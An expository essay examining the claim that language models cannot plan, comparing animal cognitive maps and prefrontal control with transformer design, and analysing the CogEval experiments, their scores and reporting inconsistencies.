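# Cognitive maps, the prefrontal cortex and the claim that language models cannot plan

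## Planning in the brain and in language models

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance where they lead. Since about 2020, researchers trained in neuroscience have argued that language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot plan or do so poorly. In their view, the models lack two abilities that animals get from their brains. The hippocampus maps how situations connect, and the prefrontal cortex keeps an animal pursuing a goal even when habit favors a different action.

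*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) gave eight language models a simple planning problem, describing a building room by room. From the lobby, a visitor can enter room 1 or room 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where the chest holds 50 dollars. The models had to say which room a visitor back in the lobby should choose to make the most money.

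The answer is room 2, and there are two ways to reach it. One is to remember that the trip through room 2 ended with the larger sum. The other is to represent which rooms connect and follow each branch to its end. If the connections change so that room 3 opens onto room 6 and room 4 onto room 5, someone who relies on the remembered trip will still say room 2, but someone who follows the branches will say room 1.

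People arguing about such cases often conflate four claims: that the models of 2023 planned badly, that they did so because they lacked a cognitive map, that they need brain-like parts, and that models of this kind can never plan. These claims differ greatly in strength. A model might fail the room problem for reasons unrelated to maps. It might also be possible for a model to solve the problem without anything like a hippocampus.

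### Maps in animals

In the 1940s, the American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats form a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect that lets them find routes they have never taken. Later researchers widened the term to cover states and items of any kind. Tolman's opponents, the stimulus-response theorists, thought that learning a maze meant strengthening the links between what a rat senses and what it does, much as a telephone switchboard connects incoming calls to outgoing lines (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*).

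Rats that had wandered through a maze without finding food there learned the way to food, when it later appeared, faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning. If learning depended on reward to strengthen it, the earlier wandering should have taught the rats nothing useful. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to press a lever, some for water and others for a sodium solution. When experimenters later deprived them of salt, the animals that had worked for sodium pressed more than those that had worked for water, although the lever now delivered nothing. They had evidently registered the salt when they had no use for it. These results show that animals can learn things they are not rewarded for learning, but they don't show what form the knowledge takes.

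Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment gives more direct evidence about the form of the rats' representation. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a maze with three paths of different lengths to the food, in which the two shorter paths shared a stretch. Rats came to prefer the shortest path, and took the middle one when a block closed only the shortest. The experimenters then blocked the shared stretch, which closed both shorter paths. After running into the block and turning back, the rats tended to go directly to the longest path, the only one still open, instead of trying the middle path, their usual second choice. A representation in which the two shorter paths overlap predicts this behavior, but a ranking of responses by strength does not.

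The shortcut experiment is better known but has replicated less well. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked that path and opened 18 new ones that fanned out from the same platform. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 (36 per cent) took the path that led close to where the food had been, against about 8 per cent expected by chance. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed the original and the attempts to repeat it, a total of 47 experiments in 13 published studies. Animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments. More commonly they chose a path next to the one they had trained on, or had no preference.

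Duvelle and Grieves do not conclude that animals lack maps, since much other evidence supports maps, including recordings from neurons. They also report that human participants in a version of the maze could draw its layout reasonably accurately afterwards, whether or not they had taken the shortcut. A subject can therefore have a map and fail to act on it, so failure on a single map-dependent task is rather weak evidence that there is no map.

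### Place cells, grid cells and abstract maps

The neural evidence begins in 1971, when John O'Keefe recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found place cells, each of which became active only when the rat was in a particular place. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser identified grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The three shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering what the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) called an "inner GPS".

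Most place cells keep firing in the right places in the dark, so they do more than register what the rat sees. In a new environment, they fire in new places. Grid cells keep their hexagonal pattern from one environment to the next and seem to provide a measure of distance. But the comparison with GPS goes too far. Thompson and Parkinson (2024) point out in *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* that researchers discovered both kinds of cell in small, flat, uniform enclosures, which are unlike the places where wild rats live. Jeffery (2024) argues in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* that an animal's map of extended terrain is a mosaic of fragments that preserve distance to varying degrees. Another proposal is a cognitive graph, which stores some places as nodes and the paths between them as links, but leaves out exact distances.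 The six rooms form such a graph, and one can find the 50 dollars without knowing how long any corridor is. If animals rely on fragments and graphs, it would be unfair to require a language model to have a complete and uniform map.

The same brain regions also appear to map things that have no location. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, which Thompson and Parkinson describe, participants learned how competent and how popular each member of a group was, then judged in a brain scanner who would gain most from working with whom. Each person can be represented as a point on a plane, with competence on one axis and popularity on the other, and each comparison as a line between two points. A line that runs along the axes of a hexagonal lattice crosses more grid-cell firing fields than a line at another angle. Activity in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex was higher for comparisons aligned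 with those axes. The scanner measures large populations of neurons, so this is indirect evidence of grid cells, but it suggests that the brain organizes at least some social knowledge the way it organizes space.

Some findings link the cognitive map to planning. Rats at a junction often stop and look one way and then the other. Dolan and Dayan report that place cells become active at such points in a pattern consistent with the rat internally exploring possible futures, and that damage to the hippocampus eliminates the looking back and forth. People with hippocampal damage have profound difficulty imagining possible future states.

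### The prefrontal cortex and cognitive control

A map is of little use without a goal, and most neuroscientists think goals are held in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. People with damage there can still perform simple, well-practised behaviour, but they have trouble when a situation calls for something other than the usual response. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, they can learn to sort cards by colour but fail to adapt when the experimenter changes the rule to shape. In the Stroop task, they must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they struggle not to read the word instead. They also plan poorly, as shown by the Tower of London, a puzzle in which one moves coloured balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement in few moves, which is hard to solve without looking ahead.

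Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, explain these deficits by a single mechanism. Neural pathways compete to control behaviour, and other things being equal, the most practised one prevails. The prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and the means to achieve it. This activity sends bias signals to the rest of the brain that strengthen the pathway suited to the goal. Their example is a pedestrian crossing a road in England. Most of the world's pedestrians habitually look left first. While the representation "this is England" stays active, it favours the weaker response of looking right, but when the activity lapses, the pedestrian looks left again. Psychologists use the terms "cognitive control" and "executive function" for the ability to act on a goal or instruction against a stronger habitual response.

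As Miller and Cohen say, this is a theory of control more than of planning. Somebody who decides in the morning to buy groceries on the way home is unlikely to keep that goal active in the prefrontal cortex all day. They suggest that the hippocampus may store a link between the goal and the circumstances in which it applies, so that the drive home reactivates the goal in time to take the correct turn. Even on this account, planning for later depends on an exchange between the two regions, and Miller and Cohen leave its details open.

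### The parts of a plan

Dolan and Dayan set out the problem in the terms of reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring reward. There are states (being in the lobby, being in room 4), actions available in each state (going through a door), transitions, which specify the state that each action leads to, and utilities, which specify how much each state is worth. A goal is a state with high utility. The worth of a starting state s is the sum of the rewards expected from there on, with later rewards discounted. In the notation that Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language*, use,

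V(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | s₀ = s ],

where R(sₜ) is the reward in the state reached after t steps, E is the expected value and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further off. With γ at 0.9, entering room 1 is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and entering room 2 is worth 0.9² × 50 = 40.5.

This counts as planning because of how the numbers are worked out. A planner uses its knowledge of the transitions to build a tree of possible futures, with the present state at the root, and searches it forward from the root or backward from the ends of the branches. One of several proposals for how brain circuits might do this is that waves of activity spread through a neural map. In *Can the brain use waves to solve planning problems?*, Powell, Winkel and colleagues (2021) liken these waves to a standard graph-search algorithm. An animal acting from habit doesn't search, because past rewards have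 left it with a preference for the door of room 2, and it goes through that door without consulting any representation of what lies behind. Habit is fast and takes little computation, and with enough practice animals and people shift towards it. But habits are inflexible and persist after their outcomes have lost their value, so experimenters test for planning by changing a reward or a connection and watching what the subject does next.

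Under this definition, a system plans if it uses knowledge of transitions to search for actions that reach a goal, whether it is made of neurons or anything else. Momennejad and colleagues also use a functional notion of cognitive ability, one that different materials could realise. The brain is evidence of one way to plan, but showing that it is the only way requires a further argument.

### How language models produce text

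A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At a temperature setting of zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make the output more varied. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can use information from every earlier position in the text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, until it predicts a vast body of mostly human writing well. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. A model that reads about six rooms for the first time therefore has to represent how the rooms connect, if it does so at all, in its temporary internal activity.

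A standard transformer can also do only a limited amount of search before producing each token, because it applies the same fixed number of layers every time. If its reply begins with the room number, it has to compare any branches before producing that token. Chain of thought relaxes this limit by having the model first write out intermediate steps (room 1 leads to room 3, room 3 leads to room 5, and so on), each of which becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that including a few worked examples of such steps in the prompt made large models considerably better at arithmetic and other multi-step problems.

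Those models had learned from human text to write out steps. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, learned to do so through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the chains of thought that ended in correct answers more probable, so nobody needs to grade the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed few details, but it reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think before each answer (more inference-time compute). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, R1. Such models are now called reasoning models. They are odd in Dolan and Dayan's terms, because reward has reinforced their way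 of working as it would a habit, yet what it has reinforced may be a search procedure.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

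## The argument and its premises

Several papers supply parts of the argument that language models cannot plan. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. To plan flexibly, a system needs a map of how the situations in a problem connect.
2. It also needs a controller that keeps the goal active and rejects bad steps.
3. Language models have neither.
4. Therefore, language models cannot plan reliably.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but its strength depends on how one reads the claim that language models have neither a map nor a controller. If the claim covers only GPT-4 and its rivals in 2023, a later model might still acquire both through training. If it covers every transformer that learns by predicting text, no such model could acquire them, but this reading requires evidence that the design itself prevents it. GPT-4's mistakes are good evidence for the first reading but very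 little evidence for the second.

### What planning needs

Momennejad and colleagues hold a strong form of the premise about maps. They think adaptive planning requires an internal representation of the task's structure, which the planner must use to "unroll" trajectories by following connections step by step. If planning is search over known transitions, the premise is close to true by definition, because a system that knows no transitions has nothing to search. A counterexample would be a system that did not represent the connections but kept choosing well after experimenters changed a reward or a connection.

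It is less obvious that the planner has to hold the map internally. Momennejad and colleagues adapted their tasks from experiments in which people saw the states one at a time, in videos or images, and took the test only after they showed signs of learning. These people had to remember the map. The language models received the connections in writing and could draw on that text for every token they produced. Momennejad and colleagues think the two versions are comparable because in both the participant had to identify the goal and infer a route to it. Still, a model may need less of an internal map than a rat does.

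The premise about a controller is older than ChatGPT. Cooper (2017), in *Deep-learning networks and the functional architecture of executive control*, argued that deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) need subsystems that generate, monitor and switch goals and strategies without human intervention. Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio (2020) made a longer case in *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex*. They presented it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the workshop's programme, *Bridging AI and Cognitive Science (BAICS)* (2020), lists it under "Blue Sky Ideas". This was a month before OpenAI described GPT-3, so they were writing about neural networks in general. They compared what these networks did badly with what neuroscientists think the prefrontal cortex does.

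| | Neural networks in 2020 | The prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Applied their operations in a fixed order and did poorly on questions unlike those in training | Holds information for short periods, so that one step can use the result of another |
| Rules | Often failed on unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements | In monkeys, single neurons responded to a rule such as "pick the matching picture", whatever the pictures showed |
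| New situations | Game-playing networks faltered when the rules or layout of an Atari game changed slightly | Overrides habits, as the Stroop task requires |
| Planning | Mostly did not plan, or planned each time step separately | People with damage there can struggle with routines such as cooking or making coffee |

Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio start from Miller and Cohen's bias signals to explain how one brain area could do all this. They add that the area keeps a few items active and has gates that control what enters this store. It works serially because it can handle only a few items at once. They suggest this may be an advantage, since a system that can string familiar operations together in any order can deal with new problems. Dopamine signals, which carry the difference between expected and actual reward, may train the process.

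The overlap between what the prefrontal cortex does and what networks fail at is weak evidence about why they fail. The prefrontal cortex takes part in most tasks that people find mentally demanding, so it would match almost any list of demanding tasks that networks fail, whatever the cause. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title, expressing the hope that the principles at work in the prefrontal cortex "may inspire novel architectures". Reasoning models later combined two of these principles, serial steps and learning from reward, and DeepSeek's R1 did so without a separate control module. A model that kept to its goal over long tasks and caught its own errors would weaken the case for a separate controller, but it would not show that control is unnecessary.

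Russin's later work gives some support to each side. For a chapter of his dissertation, *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks* (2023), he and colleagues examined a transformer trained on a set of 112 million mathematics problems, with no component modelled on the prefrontal cortex. They gave it about 200 problems of the form (a + b)/c, where each letter stood for a single digit, and it solved them all. Problems with similar values of a + b produced similar internal activity at the plus sign (a rank correlation of 0.45), and problems with similar answers produced similar activity at the division sign (0.54). The network had apparently learned, to some extent, to work out the parts and then combine them. But such networks did poorly on problems with larger numbers or more terms than those in training. In another chapter, a different type of network handled new combinations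 much better once Russin and colleagues gave it a mechanism for top-down attention.

### Language and reasoning in the brain

One possible reason that a network that writes so well would lack a map or a controller is that, in the human brain, the regions that process language are not the ones that reason. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) uses this separation to distinguish formal from functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of a language right. A competent speaker of English says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", although the noun nearest the verb is singular, and knows that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence means using language to get things done in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding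 other people. Momennejad and colleagues class planning as functional.

Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. A set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, work out what a computer program does or think about what someone else believes. Logic, mathematics and code engage other regions, even when the problem is given in words, as it is for a language model. These regions are called the multiple demand network and include parts of the prefrontal cortex. The more damage people have in them, the worse they tend to do on tests of fluid intelligence, which measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The language areas also don't seem to track structure beyond a single clause. To follow a story, people probably rely on another set of regions,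 the default network.

The other evidence comes from people with aphasia, a language impairment usually caused by a stroke or brain degeneration. People with global aphasia can neither produce nor understand more than a few words, yet some can play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect, and find their way through complicated social situations. Chess is the most relevant example here because a player has to work out where moves lead, which means an adult can look ahead with hardly any working language.

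If a language model resembled only the brain's language areas, it would presumably write fluently and reason badly. Mahowald and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in models up to GPT-4. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. The resemblance has some independent support, since researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict how the language areas will respond to new sentences. But Mahowald and colleagues do not claim a one-to-one correspondence. They also point out that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a network that learns from text can learn more than grammar. They say they are not arguing that models that learn from language cannot acquire functional competence.

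*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that aphasia doesn't show that language and thought develop separately in a person, even though brain damage can separate them later. It adds that language may shape thinking in ways that tests of aphasia don't measure. This seems right, because most people with aphasia learned to reason long before they lost their language. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that children who gain access to language late are also late to develop social reasoning. The evidence from brains therefore supports a warning against inferring good reasoning from good prose much more than it supports the claim that a network trained on prose can't learn to reason.

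### A transformer with place cells

The claim that language models have no map might also rest on their design, but the evidence goes against this argument. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2022) compares transformers with the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, a leading model of the hippocampus. This model moves around a small world, such as a grid of squares with an object on each, and learns to predict what it will find next. It represents its location separately from the object there and stores the pairings in memory. Once it has learned that one step each north, east, south and west leads back to the start, it can predict the object on the starting square even when it arrives from a new direction.

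A transformer can do something similar with attention, the operation through which it uses earlier text. Attention computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here the current position supplies a query (a row of Q), and every available position supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The number d is the length of a key. The network scores how well the query matches each key, the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If the queries and keys represent locations and the values represent objects, attention retrieves the object that was at the present location.

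In an ordinary transformer, position encodings give each token's place in the text. Whittington, Warren and Behrens instead had each movement update the encoding, so it could come to represent a place in the world. They showed that the resulting network is closely related to the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine. After training, some of the network's units behaved like grid cells and others like place cells.

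The result makes it hard to maintain that transformers are the wrong kind of system to hold a map, but it does not settle whether GPT-4 had one. An ordinary language model receives no signal for each movement and has to infer from sentences who or what is where. The modified network also learned to predict what it would encounter, not to choose a route to a goal, so the result has no bearing on the controller. Momennejad and colleagues themselves mention the likeness between transformers and the hippocampus as one reason to think that a language model might extract a map from text.

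### Who concludes what

Momennejad and colleagues state with little hedging that the models they tested in 2023 could not plan "out of the box", meaning without added programs or special techniques. Refuting this would take evidence that those same models could plan this way, not just that a later model can.

They are more careful about the cause. They write that the failures "could be" due to a lack of understanding of cognitive maps, and their summary says "possibly". They examined only the models' answers and leave the study of internal representations to future work. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) suggests a different cause. The models often planned a move between two rooms with no door between them, yet could correctly identify that step as invalid when asked about it separately. Mondal and colleagues infer that the models could perform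 the separate functions of planning but could not reliably coordinate them to reach a goal. Momennejad describes this as a key insight of the research in a talk for Microsoft Research, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

The two diagnoses, a missing map and a lack of control, are somewhat at odds. A model that can list which rooms connect has a map in the thin sense of a cognitive graph. It lacks the ability to use the graph, which is closer to a failure of control. One could reply that a list of connections is not a map unless the system also represents how they fit together. The disagreement is then partly about the word "map", but it also affects the remedy, because a model without a map needs a better representation of the problem, while a model without control needs something that makes it check its steps.

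The papers differ in how strongly they word their proposed remedies. Momennejad and colleagues head a paragraph "LLMs need a hippocampus and prefrontal cortex", but write below it only that practical applications "may benefit" from additions for memory, planning and executive control. Mondal and colleagues built such additions, using an outside program that gives a language model several roles in turn. If these additions improve planning, they are useful, but they may not be necessary. Mahowald and colleagues write that models which succeed at real-life language use "will need to be *modular*", with a division of labour like the brain's. They allow, however, that the modules could emerge in training, in which case nobody would need to add them.

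None of these authors claims that models of this kind can never plan. Momennejad comes nearest in her talk, where she presents the research as a blueprint for "end-to-end architectures beyond transformers". Her view is that other designs would do better, which is compatible with transformers being able to plan. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of computer science, have made blunter statements.

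In his dissertation, Russin reviews older claims of impossibility in cognitive science. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could never explain how people combine familiar ideas into new ones. Ten years later Gary Marcus argued that, without built-in symbols and rules, such networks could not generalize beyond the kind of data they had learned from. Both arguments concern the use of rules rather than planning, but a claim that transformers can never plan would probably have to take a similar form. Such claims have a mixed record at best. Researchers once held that no system could learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from the statistics of text alone, a view that, according to Mahowald and colleagues, language models have since overturned. A proof that transformers can never plan would also have to cover models that use a chain of thought.

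### Parts and functions

Momennejad and colleagues accept multiple realizability, the view that different materials could realise the same ability. Even if the human brain plans with a hippocampus and a prefrontal cortex, they therefore cannot conclude that nothing can plan without such parts. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, illustrate the view with chess, which people can play on a board, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, whatever it is made of.

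McGrath and Russin apply this to the prefrontal cortex, which one could define as whatever carries out executive function. They call this a "useful shorthand" for parts of other systems that do similar work, and cite the 2020 paper by Russin, O'Reilly and Bengio as an example. But a prefrontal cortex in this sense could be made of silicon, or of anything else that can carry out executive function.

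The slogan that language models need a prefrontal cortex is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that they need some way to keep track of the goal and reject bad steps. That is plausible and close to a truism, and a model could do this within its ordinary layers or in its written chain of thought. The slogan supports adding a module only if it means that control requires a separate component. The brain's modular structure alone cannot establish this, because, as Mahowald and colleagues concede, a system without that structure could in theory behave in the same way. They recommend separate components as perhaps the "most fail-safe path" to humanlike language use.

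Findings about the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex can still suggest which functions planning involves and what may have gone wrong when a model fails. Researchers then have to test those suggestions on the model itself. In a similar case, McGrath and Russin imagine someone who has to work out the rules of chess by watching a game. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move in the same way, although a set made of coconuts would not offer that clue.

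McGrath and Russin address how to supply a missing function by citing what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "bitter lesson" of AI. Researchers have made more progress by enlarging their systems and letting them find their own solutions than by building in theories of how people think. If this holds for planning, a model is more likely to acquire control through training than through a module copied from the brain.

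## The CogEval experiments

The six-room problem comes from CogEval, the source of the main behavioural evidence in the neuroscientists' argument. Momennejad and colleagues present CogEval as a protocol for testing any cognitive ability, and use maps and planning as their example. The results clearly show that GPT-4 and competing models planned badly on some of the tasks. Whether they also show that the models had no map depends on how the tasks were designed and scored.

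### The protocol and the tasks

The protocol has four rules from experimental psychology. Researchers should define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks that earlier work supports as measures of it, use many tasks and collect many answers to each, and vary the conditions so that no result depends on one wording or layout. In early 2023, most claims about the cognitive abilities of language models were based on anecdotes or on test questions that might have been in the models' training data.

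To avoid the second problem, Momennejad and colleagues adapted experiments that had used pictures and videos, so there was no text version for a model to have read. They also referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, but it could not. This check is weak because text can influence a model that cannot recite it, but the prompts themselves were new.

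The prompts were based on six graphs, each a set of states with connections between them. The simplest is the pair of corridors in the six-room problem. Another doubles the length of the corridors and makes some of the transitions random, and a third is a tree with seven states. The remaining three are community graphs with 15, 16 and 21 states, grouped into clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. The prompts presented these graphs as numbered rooms, as places in no particular order or as people with social ties. The paper also mentions relations between objects, but the statistical analysis in the supplement does not include this category.

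The experiments used 15 kinds of task. In five, the model had to find a route, either to a goal one, two, three or more steps away or to the largest reward. In the other ten, something changed and the model had to answer again. In one shortcut task, for instance, the lobby gains a door to a new room 7, which leads directly to room 6. In one detour task, room 7 leads to room 6 by way of room 8, and the visitor finds the usual door to the richest room blocked.

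The team ran each prompt 30 times at each of three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1) on OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and davinci-003. They ran each prompt only once per temperature on Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 1, a model from Cohere, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-7B. Since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the results for the OpenAI models deserve more weight.

### Two changes to the six rooms

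Most of the tasks that involve a change are revaluation tests or similar to them. In reward revaluation, the money changes while the map stays the same. Suppose someone who knows the six rooms is placed in room 3, walks to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there instead of 10, while room 6 still holds 50. Back in the lobby, the visitor should choose room 1.

In transition revaluation, the chests keep their original contents but rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations. Room 1 now leads to the 50 dollars, so it is again the right choice. In both tests, the visitor learns about the change without going through room 1 or room 2, so a visitor who acts from habit fails both and one who searches forward passes both.

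A method called the successor representation would pass the first test and fail the second. It stores, for each starting state, how often one can expect to visit every other state later on, with later visits discounted. Let T be the table of single steps, so that T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Then T² gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The table of expected visits is

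M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state itself. If R lists the reward in each state, the values of all the states are

V = MR.

This is the same sum of discounted rewards as before, with the rewards factored out. *Reward Bases*, a computational paper on how animals might learn about several kinds of reward, shows this by moving the brackets. A learner that has stored M can therefore adjust to any change in the rewards immediately, by multiplying M by the new rewards.

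With γ at 0.9, the row of M for room 1 has 1 for room 1, 0.9 for room 3, 0.81 for room 5 and 0 for everything else. The row for room 2 has 1 for room 2, 0.9 for room 4 and 0.81 for room 6. The values that follow are these:

| | Room 1, from stored M | Room 2, from stored M | Room 1, correct value | Room 2, correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first learned | 8.1 | 40.5 | 8.1 | 40.5 |
| Room 5 now holds 100 dollars | 81 | 40.5 | 81 | 40.5 |
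| Rooms 3 and 4 now lead to rooms 6 and 5 | 8.1 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 8.1 |

After the doors change, the stored table still gives room 2 a higher value than room 1. Walking on from rooms 3 and 4 corrects their rows, but the rows for rooms 1 and 2 change only when the visitor starts from those rooms again. The table becomes inconsistent because room 3 now has a value of 45 and room 1 a value of 8.1, although room 1 leads only to room 3.

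The successor representation also fails a third test, policy revaluation, in which only the rewards change. Suppose room 3 has a second door, to an empty closet that the visitor has learned to ignore, so the closet's entry in the row for room 1 is 0. If 100 dollars appear in the closet, the value of room 1 computed from the stored table is still 8.1, whereas a search would find the new route and give a value of 81. The stored visits reflect the visitor's old choices, but the best choice in room 3 has changed.

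In experiments published in 2017, Momennejad and a different group of colleagues looked for this pattern in people. In the first, 58 participants watched sequences of pictures arranged like the six rooms. They then saw the later parts of the sequences with either the rewards or the transitions swapped, and rated which starting picture they preferred. Their preferences shifted less, and they took longer to answer, when the transitions had been swapped than when the rewards had. In another experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. Fewer of them switched to the better first move after a transition or policy change than after a reward change.

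The participants adjusted at least partly to the changed transitions, which they could not have done with a successor representation alone. They did not handle all the changes equally well, as they would have with full search. The researchers concluded that people combine the two methods. Even people who have learned a small map thoroughly therefore fall short of an ideal planner on these tests, but nobody infers from this that they have no map.

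### The scores

In CogEval a score of 1 means that a model gave every correct answer a conversation called for. The averages for four of the models were as follows:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Goal n steps away | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
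| Route to the largest reward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Shortcut, with a chain-of-thought prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 could nearly always find a neighbouring state, but its performance fell steadily as the goal moved further away. It did worst on policy revaluation. Its scores do not follow the human pattern, because it did almost as well after a change in transitions as after a change in rewards, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a change in transitions. The successor representation predicts trouble with both transition and policy changes. These comparisons are tentative because the averages pool results from different graphs. GPT-4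 scored 0.73 on transition revaluation with chance transitions, although this version sounds harder than the plain one.

The choice of graph explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model, and temperature had no detectable effect. Graph size did not fully explain the differences between graphs, since the models did worse on the seven-state tree than on the longer corridors, and worse on the 15-state community graph than on the 16-state one, which has more paths between its clusters.

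Some of the models' errors on the shortcut task may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt. The prompt adds a new room 7 and asks which room from the lobby leads to the path "where one can make the most money". Room 7 is the intended answer because it is a shortcut to 50 dollars. But room 2 leads to the same amount by a longer route, and there is no reward for arriving sooner, so room 2 is also a defensible answer to the question as worded.

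GPT-4's jump from 0.56 to 1.00 with a chain-of-thought prompt is hard to interpret for the same reason. The prompt may have helped the model search, or it may have made the question clearer. It also lowered some scores. GPT-4 fell from 0.54 to 0.50 on a version of the shortcut task with a teleportation portal, and davinci-003 fell from 0.49 to 0.09 on the plain shortcut task.

### Errors in the reporting

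The paper appeared in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The published version repeats several inconsistencies from the September preprint. The abstract lists eight models, the methods section mentions ten, and the table of scores has nine columns. The ninth column is for Pythia-20B, which is missing from the list of models.

The test statistics also differ. The text gives 11 degrees of freedom for the effects of model, graph, domain and temperature. A table gives 7, 5, 2 and 2, as expected for eight models, six graphs, three domains and three temperatures, so the table is probably right. For the effect of domain, the text gives a chi-squared value of 304.06 and the table gives 458.74. Momennejad and colleagues report other values in the supplement, including 7,247.30 for the effect of graph, compared with 3,431.53 in the main paper.

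The paper's reported standard errors look like standard deviations. Bard's score for goals two steps away is 0.25, with an "error" of 0.50. One success in four attempts would give a standard deviation of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.25. The number of repetitions is also uncertain. According to the supplement, each combination of model, task, graph, domain and temperature had between 1 and 30 runs, with a mean of 7.1. If the three OpenAI models had received 30 runs throughout and the other five models one, the mean would be about 12, not 7.1.

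None of this overturns the broad findings. In both sets of statistics, the graph has the largest effect and temperature has a negligible one, and the decline in GPT-4's scores with distance is too large to be an error in a table. But it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the difference between a score of 0.60 and one of 0.67.

### Listing connections and chaining them

The most informative failures came from the community graphs. Momennejad and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the shortest path to a state in the next cluster. It failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0 and succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time at temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The runs at higher temperatures are better evidence that the problem was beyond GPT-4, because a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, so those 30 failures amount to little more than one.

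The models' plans contained three kinds of error. Some plans used connections that did not exist, such as a move between two rooms with no door between them. More than 20 per cent of GPT-4's four-step plans had this error. Some routes were longer than necessary, at times taking several steps to reach a neighbouring state, and some looped back to places already visited.

Yet the models did well when the researchers asked them to list the connections, in the form (room 1, open door, room 3). They evidently could extract the individual facts from the prompt but couldn't combine them into a route. Careless reading does not explain this. If GPT-4's only weakness had been a 1 per cent chance of misreading each connection, it would have found goals three steps away about 97 per cent of the time (0.99³), but it found them only 55 per cent of the time. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough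 because the tasks did not all use the same graphs and the paper reports no score for the lists.

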